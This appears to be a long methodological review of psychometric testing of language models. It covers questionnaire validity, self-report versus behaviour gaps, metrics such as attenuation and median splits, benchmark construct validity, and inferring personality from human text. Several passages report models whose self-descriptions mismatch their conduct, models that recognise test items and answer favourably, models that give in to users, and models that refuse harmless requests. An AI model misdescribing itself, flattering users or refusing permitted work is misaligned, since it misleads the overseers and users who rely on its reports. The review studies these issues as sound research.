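Even a model without response bias might not be comparable with people. Before comparing two groups, psychologists check for *measurement invariance*, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait answer in the same way whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

P(answers | trait, group) = P(answers | trait)

If equally extraverted people in Boston and San Francisco interpret an item differently, a gap between the cities' average scores may come from that difference in interpretation rather than a difference in extraversion.

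One way to check is to look at which items' answers correlate. In human samples, the items of the 60-item BFI-2, a later version of the Big Five Inventory, fall into five groups that match the five traits. Sühr and colleagues collected 100 completed questionnaires from each of three models under each of several conditions, mostly by giving the model personas such as "I love to hike". None of the models reproduced the five groups. GPT-4 partly separated statements from their opposites, and the other two did so less or not at all.

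An extraversion score of 4 from one of these models therefore can't be interpreted like a person's 4. Sühr and colleagues say that the questionnaire may measure something different in models, or that models may not have personality in the human sense. Another possible explanation is that the personas didn't differ enough for the usual groups to appear, since a fondness for hiking indicates little about most of the five traits.

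### Items that reveal what they measure

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared the questionnaire answers of eight open models with the replies those models were likely to give to users. They used an existing collection of 104 real questions and dilemmas, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had completed questionnaires and rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. The researchers therefore knew which replies appealed to agreeable people, for example. They calculated how likely each model was to give each reply and used these probabilities to rank the model's traits from strongest to weakest.

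The 44-item and 10-item Big Five questionnaires ranked the five traits similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The ranking based on replies had a correlation of only 0.26 with the 44-item questionnaire and 0.11 with the 10-item one. A ranking of five traits is a crude measure, and the correlation with the 44-item questionnaire ranged from −0.50 for one model to 0.90 for another. The probability of a reply also depends on its wording and length, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for length. People's questionnaire answers did help to predict which replies they would identify with, so the replies have some relation to personality.

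The wording of the questionnaires may explain part of the gap. An item about having "a forgiving nature" makes it obvious that the test is about agreeableness, while a dilemma about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend does not. When Song and colleagues asked models which trait an item measured, their average F1 score was 0.83 for the 44-item questionnaire and 0.09 for the replies to users.

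A model can recognise an agreeableness item and give the answer its training favours, which for a chatbot is usually the kind and cooperative one. It will then answer all such items alike, so the test will look reliable even if the model isn't especially agreeable with users. Models also tend towards desirable traits in stories they write without being given a personality profile. People also guess what questionnaires measure and give flattering answers, but psychologists have long compared human answers with other evidence about the same people.

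Song and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting the items. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the original Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to accounted for 49% of the variation in a model's answers. After the rewriting, this fell to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On a questionnaire about values, it fell less, from 53% to 43%. Some of the models' consistency therefore came from recognising what the items measured. TRAIT may have the same problem, since its answers were clear enough for experts to identify almost every time.

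### Comparing answers with actions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, then a set of tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, is told that the user disagrees, and can change its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

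Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in that direction. Prompting a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but had little effect on whether it gave in to users. Apart from these persona experiments, the variation within each model came from small changes to the prompt and the sampling settings, which may not have changed its personality enough to affect the tasks.

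The Big Five may also be too broad to predict what a model does in a specific task. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and one specific action rarely exceeds 0.20. In a second study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the same group (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about the particular behaviour they were about to test, such as whether the models intended to turn over cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 on risk-taking, honesty and giving in to users, which is similar to results for people. Big Five scores still had almost no predictive value.

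When the task was moved to a separate conversation, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for giving in to users it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The earlier questions had apparently influenced the behaviour while they were still in the conversation, so the answers hadn't revealed a lasting tendency. Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive correlation overall. On stereotyping, the correlation was negative in both conditions, so the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were.

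*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found similar reversals with realistic tasks. Across 17 models, scores on questionnaires about sexism and racism were negatively correlated with bias in the reference letters the models wrote and the neighbourhoods they recommended. A developer who picked the model with the least sexist answers could therefore choose one that writes more biased letters.

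### Instruments designed for models

One response to these failures is to replace questions about human activities such as parties with questions about what chatbots do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five groups, which Contreras called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each group was internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, and Contreras found the same groups when analyzing each half of the data separately.

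The models also produced 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A panel of three models rated every reply for the same five characteristics, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Characteristic | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
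| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings averaged only 0.09. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness. Human and model raters largely agreed about which models were cautious, so there was a consistent difference to predict, but the models' own answers didn't predict it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, each correlation is uncertain, and even the one for verbosity could plausibly be zero. But the average is precise enough to rule out a moderate correlation.

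In the first row, the responsiveness scale correlated 0.53 with model ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, so it would look fairly valid if models were the only observers. The models that did the rating may share an idea of a good assistant with the models that described themselves. Contreras treats this explanation as suggestive because there were so few models, but human ratings are clearly the safer criterion.

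In Contreras's study, better questions produced more consistent answers but not more accurate ones. This answers the objection that earlier tests failed only because they borrowed human traits.

### Richer persona prompts

Another objection is that researchers have given models too little personality to act on. A few adjectives may be enough for a model to answer a questionnaire but not to decide what to do in a card game. A fuller persona, or instructions on how to apply it, might make the model's behavior match its answers.

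Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models fuller personas, using 30 varied character descriptions. This made the models' answers more consistent between conversations, but if a model's answers hadn't predicted its behaviour in a separate conversation before, they still didn't.

Instructions on how to apply a persona have worked better. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used 11 decision tasks that they had first tried on people, keeping only those in which people's decisions were related to their questionnaire scores. Before each decision, they had the model state its personality traits, identify which ones the situation involved, and work out how to act consistently with them. This reduced the gap between questionnaire scores and decisions in 12 of the 13 models compared.

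That is useful for a designer who wants a character to behave as described. It is weaker evidence that the model has a trait of its own, because the prompt tells it to make its actions match its description. A small gap can also mislead. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, had a smaller gap than people, but only because both its answers and its decisions stayed near the middle of the scale.

### When a score would describe a trait

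Because traits are lasting, researchers would first need to show that the behaviour itself is stable across conversations, topics and wordings. In the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, a model's stereotyping met part of this requirement, as it was almost identical in separate conversations (r = 0.98), but its readiness to give in to users was not stable (r = −0.02). If the models tested had no lasting tendency to give in, no questionnaire could measure one.

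The score would then have to predict that behaviour in new conversations where the questionnaire isn't visible and nobody has told the model how to act. A single action is weak evidence of a broad trait, even in people, so each model would need many tasks and several human raters who don't know its score. The prediction should also be specific. If a guardedness score predicted long replies as accurately as it predicted refusals, it would probably be measuring something else. The result would also have to hold for models that weren't used to choose the items.

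*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) tests each persona with questionnaire items, choices in scenarios and open-ended questions. Agreement among the three would be better evidence than consistent questionnaire answers, but all three still rely on questioning the persona instead of observing it at work.

None of the questionnaires described here has met the full standard. The best candidates are narrow, such as Contreras's verbosity scale and the honesty questions that kept most of their predictive power in a separate conversation. For now, a developer who needs to know how cautious a model is should have people rate a sample of its replies, and call the result a measure of caution in that kind of conversation.

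## Measurement error and misleading scores

Human ratings and self-reports are better criteria than a model's description of itself, but the usual scores for comparing a model against these criteria can mislead. They can understate a model's quality when a questionnaire is noisy, or overstate it when the scoring is lenient.

### Repeatable but wrong

Suppose four people rate their own extraversion as 2, 4, 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model reads their interviews and scores them 1, 1, 5 and 5, then gives the same scores on a second and third run. Its repeatability is perfect, with an intraclass correlation of 1, but its correlation with the self-reports is 0. It may be scoring how much each person talked, which doesn't change between runs. More runs can't expose this mistake because they only reveal errors that vary from run to run.

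*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* reports a study of posts from 1,214 Facebook users. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each scored every user ten times, and the ten-run averages had a reliability of at least 0.947 for every trait. The two models also agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.78 on posts from the same year. But even the scores that combined both models and two years of posts had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.23 with users' self-reports. Agreement between models, like agreement between annotators, can't replace checking the scores against a criterion such as self-reports.

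### How noise lowers a correlation

When a model's estimates correlate weakly with self-reports, the questionnaire may be partly to blame. The standard theory treats each score as a true value plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. Random errors in two separate measures don't rise and fall together, so they add nothing to the variation that the two sets of scores share. They do spread each set out, however. A correlation compares the shared variation with the total spread, so it shrinks. Psychologists call this *attenuation*:

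observed r = true r × √(reliability of predictor × reliability of criterion)

For the interview participants, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, report a reliability of 0.693 for self-reported conscientiousness. The model's own conscientiousness scores were perfectly repeatable in the earlier study of the same interviews, so the highest correlation to expect is

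√(1.00 × 0.693) ≈ 0.83

Even perfect estimates of everyone's true conscientiousness would correlate only about 0.83 with their questionnaire answers. In that earlier study, the best correlation Zhu and colleagues found for any trait was 0.25, also for conscientiousness. Dividing 0.25 by 0.83 to correct for noise in the questionnaire gives about 0.30, which raises the share of variation the model accounts for from 6% to 9%. The noise therefore explains little of the model's poor result. A fine-tuned model in the 2026 study reached 0.718 for the same trait, so the questionnaire did not limit correlations to about 0.25.

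The correction leaves a correlation of zero at zero, however unreliable the questionnaire is. It also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a bad day makes someone gloomy in both the interview and the questionnaire, the observed correlation may be too high. To estimate how well a model would work in practice, researchers should correct only for noise in the criterion, because a clinic would have to use the model's scores, noise included.

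### The reliability of two questions

The figure of 0.693 is a Cronbach's alpha. With two items that vary equally, alpha depends only on the correlation between them:

alpha = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.53 between two items gives an alpha of 0.69, and a correlation of 0.27 gives 0.43, roughly the value for openness in the interview sample. But the BFI-10 measures each trait with two items chosen to cover different sides of it. Someone with an active imagination may have no interest in art and give the same two answers every month. Alpha treats the difference between those answers as error, although the person is answering consistently.

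Alpha can be much lower than consistency over time, so the choice between them has a large effect on the correction. *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education* found internal consistencies of 0.35 to 0.55 for its version of the BFI-10, and cites an average correlation of 0.75 when people take the questionnaire twice. In *Who feels like they belong?*, a study of college students, openness had an alpha of 0.22 on the first occasion and a reliability of 0.53 across two occasions.

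| Reliability figure for the BFI-10 | Value | Highest correlation to expect | An observed 0.25 corrects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, alpha, college students | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Openness, two occasions, same students | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Conscientiousness, alpha, interview participants | 0.693 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Average over traits, two occasions | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

A researcher who relied on the first figure would more than double the correlation. The figures based on two occasions are usually the better choice for a two-item scale, but real change in a trait lowers them, and a lasting habit of flattering oneself raises them. They also don't show what two questions leave out. *Teacher Personality Predicts Emotional Well-Being and Academic Achievement in Students* cites correlations of 0.74 to 0.89 between the BFI-10 and the 44-item questionnaire it came from, so the short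 form misses some of what the longer one measures.

### Turning scores into "high" and "low"

Many studies divide people into "high" and "low" groups and report how often the model picks the right one. A common method is a median split, which puts half the people in each group. If two sets of scores are normally distributed and researchers split both at the median, the expected agreement is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

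with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.30 this gives 0.597, or about 60%. "Correct for 60% of people" may sound more impressive than "accounts for 9% of the variation", but both describe the same weak relation, and tossing a coin would give 50%. A correlation of 0.50 gives 67% and one of 0.70 gives 75%.

The formula also limits how much accuracy is believable. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.75, even a model that predicted the true trait perfectly would match the median-split label only 83% of the time. Zhu and colleagues (2026) list two earlier systems with accuracies of about 88% on high/low labels. On evenly split, normally distributed scores, that would require a correlation above 0.9 between predictions and questionnaire scores, which is higher than the typical correlation of 0.887 when the same people take a long HEXACO questionnaire twice. Perhaps one label was much more common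 than the other, or text from the same people was in both the training and test data. An accuracy figure like this means little without the share of people in each group and a statistic such as kappa.

Splitting also discards information about the people. Suppose everyone who scores above 6 on the BFI-10's 2-to-10 range counts as an extravert. Someone who scores 7 then gets the same label as someone who scores 10, and the opposite label from someone who scores 6. Even if researchers split only the self-reports and not the model's estimates, a correlation of 0.30 drops to about 0.24.

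The yes/no labels in *Essays*, the collection of student writing, also depend on the year each student took part. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) reports that the 2,467 students took part between 1997 and 2004, and that the questionnaire wasn't the same every year. The dataset's makers marked a student "yes" if they scored above that year's average. Two students with identical answers could therefore receive opposite labels because they took part in different years, and a model given only the essay has no access to the year's average. Piastra and Catellani converted the raw scores to a common numerical scale, which left 2,347 usable records.

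Personality types involve several such splits. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts people into 16 types by four either/or choices, such as introvert or extravert. A well-known dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing website, pairs these types with posts from a forum called PersonalityCafe. Suppose a model's estimates correlated 0.30 with the score behind each choice, and the four choices were unrelated and evenly split. The model would get each choice right about 60% of the time but all four right only 13% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Some researchers have also converted these types into Big Five labels to enlarge their training data. The conversion can't restore the scores lost in the splits, and Myers-Briggs has no scale for neuroticism, one of the Big Five traits.

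The practice continues in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), which reports how often predicted Myers-Briggs types were right or one letter off, and how often Big Five predictions matched once scores were split into high and low at 21. In one condition, the openness predictions matched for 92% of 26 people. If nearly all of them scored above 21, a model that always answered "high" would do about as well.

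People sometimes need a yes/no answer, for instance when a clinic has to decide whom to call back. The clinic can choose a cut-off that suits that decision and apply it to numerical scores. If a benchmark stores only yes/no labels, its users can't choose a different cut-off.

### Near misses

Some studies give credit for predictions within one level of the correct one. With three levels (low, moderate and high), the only errors that don't get credit are predicting low for a high scorer and high for a low scorer. A model that always answers "moderate" therefore scores 100%, regardless of the text it is given. Random guessing scores 78% if the three levels are equally common.

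Almost exactly this happened in Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*. When asked to reason step by step, Meta's Llama model was within one level for everybody on three of the five traits, and its answers became more concentrated in the moderate range. Across all the models and traits in that comparison, Cohen's kappa never exceeded 0.11, and most values were near zero or negative. The within-one-level figure would be more informative beside the score for always answering "moderate".

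### Low error without a correlation

Average error has a similar weakness. Researchers often report the *root mean square error*: they square each person's error, average the squares and take the square root. The average before the last step breaks down as

mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (SD of predictions)² + (SD of self-reports)² − 2 × r × (SD of predictions) × (SD of self-reports)

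where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean. The correlation appears only in the last term. If a model gives everyone nearly the same score, the SD of its predictions is close to zero and the last term almost disappears, so the correlation hardly affects the error. If self-reports also vary little, the error will be low even though the model can't tell one person from another.

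In the interview data, for example, participants' openness scores had a mean of 3.35 and an SD of only 0.63, compared with an SD of 1.30 for conscientiousness. Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported their lowest root mean square error, 0.73, for openness. Predicting 3.35 for everyone would have produced an error of 0.63. The group's mean wouldn't be available in advance, but always predicting 3, the middle of the scale, would have produced an error of 0.72.

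Ranking traits by a model's average error can therefore reverse the order given by correlation. In the 2026 study, GPT-5 mini had its smallest average error on openness, where its correlation with self-reports was −0.03. Its highest correlation was 0.16, for conscientiousness, where its average error was more than twice as large. Piastra and Catellani found the same pattern in Twitter messages. GPT-4o gave most users high openness scores, and most users had given themselves high scores too, so its scores looked accurate. But the correlation was negative, so the model got the group's overall level roughly right while ranking the users within it slightly in the wrong order.

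A weak comparison can make low error look even better. The Facebook study calculated how much the models reduced squared error compared with random guesses between 1 and 7, and reported this as an "R²" of 0.72 for openness. The correlation was 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the differences between people, not the 72% that readers may infer. The published errors imply that answering 4 for everyone would have scored at least 0.55 for openness on the same measure, and at least 0.47 for conscientiousness, where the models scored 0.17.

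### Measuring one trait and not another

A model's scores can correlate fairly well with the right questionnaire even if the model is partly measuring something else. For example, it might score anyone who speaks fluently highly on every good trait. Psychologists therefore check that measures of the same trait agree (*convergent validity*) and that measures of different traits agree less (*discriminant validity*). In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once by measuring several traits with several methods. The table shows invented correlations for two traits, each measured by self-report and by a model that reads interviews.

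| | Extraversion, self-report | Conscientiousness, self-report | Extraversion, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, self-report | 0.20 | | |
| Extraversion, model | **0.40** | 0.15 | |
| Conscientiousness, model | 0.15 | **0.35** | 0.65 |

The bold figures compare the same trait across methods. They are clearly above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity. They are also higher than the two figures of 0.15, which compare different traits across methods. But the model's two ratings correlate 0.65 with each other, while people's own ratings of the two traits correlate only 0.20. Much of the model's conscientiousness rating probably reflects the same general impression as its extraversion rating. Readers would not see this if a paper reported only the bold figures.

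*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* applied the stricter checks to its simulated people, treating its three kinds of question as the methods. In one dataset, 99% of 360 tests showed a significant correlation for the same trait across methods, but only 68% also passed both comparisons with other traits. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were among the hardest to tell apart from other traits. Both are parts of openness, so some of that overlap may be real.

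Low correlations between different traits mean little if measures of the same trait don't correlate either. Harry and colleagues scored the same texts with two programs and found an average correlation of only 0.06 for matching traits. They correctly note that correlations between different traits were similarly low, so neither program systematically confused one trait with another, but two sets of random scores would also show low correlations between different traits.

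*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. For about two weeks, 108 adults recorded roughly a minute a day about the day's most significant event and filled in a questionnaire on five kinds of psychological difficulty, such as detachment and disinhibition. Six models rated the transcripts, and the researchers averaged their ratings. Each averaged rating correlated most strongly with the self-report of the same difficulty. These correlations averaged 0.42 for differences between people and 0.28 for day-to-day changes within a person. For three of the difficulties, the models' ratings and the self-reports also related to dozens of other measures in similar ways. The patterns were less similar for antagonism and anankastia (a rigid need for control).

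In *AI Psychometrics* (2026), answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 passed tests of both convergent and discriminant validity, while answers from Llama 2 failed only the convergent test. But the paper's statistics mainly measure whether items meant to measure the same thing group together, and the work on response bias showed that a model's answers can agree with one another because of the answer format.

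### Applying the same test to benchmarks

Researchers can treat benchmarks as tests and models as the test-takers. Benchmarks of the same ability should then rank models more similarly than benchmarks of different abilities do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by what the benchmarks' makers said they measured. They dropped eight benchmarks because the scores were unreliable or hardly differed between models.

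Safety benchmarks in the same group often disagreed. Bias benchmarks sometimes ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders, as did benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. Benchmarks of general abilities had the opposite problem, because a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark.

Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they measured the same concept or used the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept. When the researchers grouped formats only by whether a language model did the grading, sharing a concept no longer raised agreement.

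They also found that some benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the passage states only that they often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. Other benchmarks fit their names well. For example, scores on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated far more with scores on similar tests than with any of the general abilities the team examined.

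Two safety benchmarks can disagree without either being faulty, since "bias" can refer to several things. High agreement between benchmarks of different abilities is hard to interpret, because some models are better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier analysis of 591 models in which one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that such a factor largely stands in for model size, although size explained only about a quarter of it in that analysis. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects a set of separate abilities, and benchmark scores depend on those abilities and on measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a method that does not account for measurement error.

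The same problems could easily affect psychological benchmarks, although none of the eleven concepts in the study by Desai and colleagues was personality or emotion. Scores on two emotion benchmarks might correlate because both use multiple choice, or because larger models do better on both. Desai and colleagues have released their scores, so the makers of a new emotion benchmark could run it on some of the same models and check whether it mostly measures reasoning.

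## How accuracy changes with the kind of human text

The correlation between a model's ratings and people's self-reports depends on what the people wrote or said, and the same model may judge the same people well from one kind of text and badly from another. Much of the theory behind this comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who worked on it in the 1940s and 1950s, mainly by studying how people judge the size and distance of objects.

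### Cues and what they indicate

People infer distance and intelligence from *cues*, such as how high an object appears in a picture, and these cues are sometimes misleading. Brunswik used the term *ecological validity* for the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) gives preliminary figures from magazine photographs. Height in the picture had an ecological validity of about 0.6 as a cue to distance, and brightness about 0.2. Physical cues to mental traits were weaker still. The correlation between people's height and their IQ, among the best-established results of its kind, was about 0.10 to 0.15.

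Brunswik separated a cue's ecological validity from its *utilisation*, the weight a judge gives it. In the paragraph about Dana's party, going home at ten is a cue. Its ecological validity is the correlation, across real people and parties, between leaving early and scoring low on extraversion. A model can give this cue a lot of weight even if its validity is close to zero, and a circular test on synthetic text won't expose the mistake.

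### Sampling situations as well as people

A cue that works in one setting may fail in another, so Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called *representative design*. Wolf (2005) explains in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design* that such a study may need only a few participants, or even one, if it covers a large and varied set of situations from their normal lives.

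In Brunswik's demonstration, an assistant repeatedly stopped a university student during her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. Over 93 situations, her estimates correlated with the true sizes at about 0.99 (on a logarithmic scale, since the objects varied widely in size). The result applies to only one person, but it covers a wide range of the things she looked at.

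Brunswik contrasts this with a wartime test of depth perception. Military recruits had to line up rods at equal distances, in a setting that removed nearly every cue to depth except the difference between the two eyes' views. Their results did not correlate appreciably with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aeroplane, which offer many other cues.

Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, complains of a "double standard" in psychology. Researchers would have dozens or hundreds of people judge the same person's personality, then draw conclusions about how well people judge others in general. Benchmark makers can easily make a similar mistake. If a thousand people each write about their weekend, the researchers have sampled many people but only one writing task.

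### Why "real-world" names no single standard

Most researchers now use "ecological validity" more loosely, to mean how closely a study resembles the real world. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* objects that they seldom say which part of the world they mean. One of its examples is a study in which pairs of people rarely looked at each other while baking a cake together. The researchers concluded that they couldn't generalise about how much people look at their partners in "any given real-world interaction". But baking a cake, sharing a meal and sitting in a waiting room are all real-world situations, and there is no reason to expect people to look at each other equally often in all three.

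Hammond calls the real world "an absurd concept" for this purpose. But Kihlstrom, in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both meanings because the validity of an experiment's cues determines whether its findings apply elsewhere. The looser meaning does little harm if researchers name the setting they have in mind. If they don't, "realistic" is hard to judge, which may be why the expert reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study agreed so poorly about how closely benchmark tasks resemble real use.

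A more useful approach is to compare a test's people, situation, prompt and purpose with those of its intended use.

The *people* are the easiest to check. The users in one large Facebook study had an average age of 24, so its results may not apply to a clinic's retired patients. The *situation* affects what people are willing to reveal. *From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026) used recordings of 374 people in China, most of them young employees, made as part of workplace training sessions. Yang and Li suspected that people in this setting would be reluctant to show distress, making neuroticism harder to detect.

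Their study also shows how much the prompt matters. Participants looked at a picture of numbered characters and said which one was most like them at work, in their family and among friends, then which they liked most and least. Yang and Li classified 91% of the answers about friends as direct self-description, but under 4% of the answers about the favourite character, because most people described someone they admired. Scoring all five answers the same way may therefore confuse traits a person admires with traits they have.

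*Purpose* is what the writer hopes to achieve. A job applicant wants to seem conscientious, while someone asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet isn't trying to make an impression. Text from volunteers with nothing at stake may not represent applicants' answers, even if the people, setting and question are the same.

### The same traits from different texts

Several studies have compared language models' ratings with people's own Big Five scores. Most test models *zero-shot*, meaning with instructions but no examples or further training. An early one, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 200 most recent status updates of each of 1,000 Facebook users. The posts dated from 2012 or earlier and averaged 17 words. The correlation between the models' ratings and self-reports averaged 0.29, compared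 with 0.37 in an earlier study that had trained a program for the task on posts from the same source.

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, studied live conversations rather than old posts. In February 2024, 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot, then filled in the 60-item BFI-2 questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first was told only that it was a helpful assistant, the second was told to get to know the user, and the third was told to do that and also rate the user's Big Five traits without the user noticing. GPT-4 then scored every transcript.

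*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) used more structured conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short chats with each of 33 people, four for each trait, and asked follow-up questions when it needed more information.

| Study | Text | Model | Questionnaire | Correlation with self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook posts from each of 1,000 users | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100 items (IPIP) | 0.29 on average |
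| *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* | Two years of Facebook posts from 1,214 Italian users | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged | 10 items (TIPI) | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a helpful assistant | GPT-4 | 60 items (BFI-2) | 0.12 on average |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a bot getting to know the user | GPT-4 | 60 items (BFI-2) | 0.22 on average |
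| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a bot probing for traits | GPT-4 | 60 items (BFI-2) | 0.44 on average |
| Yang and Li | Five spoken answers about a picture, 374 people | A language model, with further training on questionnaire scores | 60 items (BFI-2) | 0.26 on average |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided chats with each of 33 people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 items (IPIP) | 0.38 to 0.58 |

The rows differ in people, models, questionnaires and amount of text, so most differences in accuracy between them can't be attributed to the kind of text. The three chatbot rows are the exception, because only the bot's instructions differed. The correlation of 0.46 in the last row comes from only 33 people, so it is compatible with anything from about 0.14 to 0.69.

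Language models can also infer personality from spontaneous speech. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used seven commercial models to rate more than 160 people in two samples. People in one sample recorded whatever was passing through their minds, and those in the other kept daily video diaries. The models' ratings agreed with self-reports at least as well as several established measures do, including ratings by people who know the person. Agreement was strongest when the researchers averaged the models' ratings. The ratings also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is useful evidence because it doesn't depend only on one questionnaire.

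This agreement is weaker than in the generated life stories but stronger than in the Facebook studies, perhaps because people say more about themselves in a diary or a stream of thought than in a post for their friends.

### Prompts that invite trait-relevant answers

If accuracy depends on how much relevant information a text contains, researchers should be able to improve it by asking for that information. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a large collection of written answers to open-ended prompts, some generic and others meant to draw out information about a particular trait. Scores from the trait-specific prompts agreed better with self-reports.

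The researchers attribute this to "narrative units", their term for pieces of information about a trait. A trait-specific prompt leads people to include more of these units, and answers with more units agree better with self-reports. For example, someone who writes about their weekend may never mention how they plan their work. If the prompt asks about a deadline they nearly missed, they will probably say whether they made a plan, whether they stuck to it and how they felt about it.

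The chatbot experiment fits this account. When the bot probed for traits, its ratings accounted for about 20% of the variation in self-reports, compared with just over 1% when it acted as an assistant. People rated the probing conversations about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the ones in which the bot was just getting to know them.

But a conversation can feel natural without being typical of how people use chatbots. Participants rated the assistant the least natural of the three bots, although it was the closest to ordinary use. A company that wants to profile customers from existing chat logs should expect accuracy nearer 0.12 than 0.44, because nobody in those logs asked the customers about themselves.

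Pointed prompts also make the text more like a questionnaire. Matšenas and colleagues asked, for example, whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. They avoided naming traits and preferred questions about actual behaviour, but a reply to this one is still a self-description. A man who wrongly thinks he is sociable may say so both to the chatbot and on the questionnaire, and the two will agree. The correlation then shows that the model understood what he said about himself, but not that it could infer his personality from his behaviour.

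Whether this is a problem depends on how the model will be used. A clinic that plans to ask every patient the same ten questions should test its model on answers to those questions, however artificial the answers are, because that is what the model will read. The same answers would be a poor test of a model that reads patients' emails.

### How well people judge each other

A correlation of 0.4 is easier to interpret beside human accuracy, which also falls short of 1. Brunswik had 25 students judge 46 soldiers from photographs of their faces and compared the average judgements with ratings by other soldiers who knew them well. The correlations were around 0.35 for energy and likability, but practically zero for intelligence.

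The students also made the kind of error that tests of discriminant validity are meant to detect: their ratings of different traits correlated at about 0.6 to 0.85, as though they all came from one general impression. In the acquaintances' ratings, intelligence correlated with the other traits at no more than 0.28.

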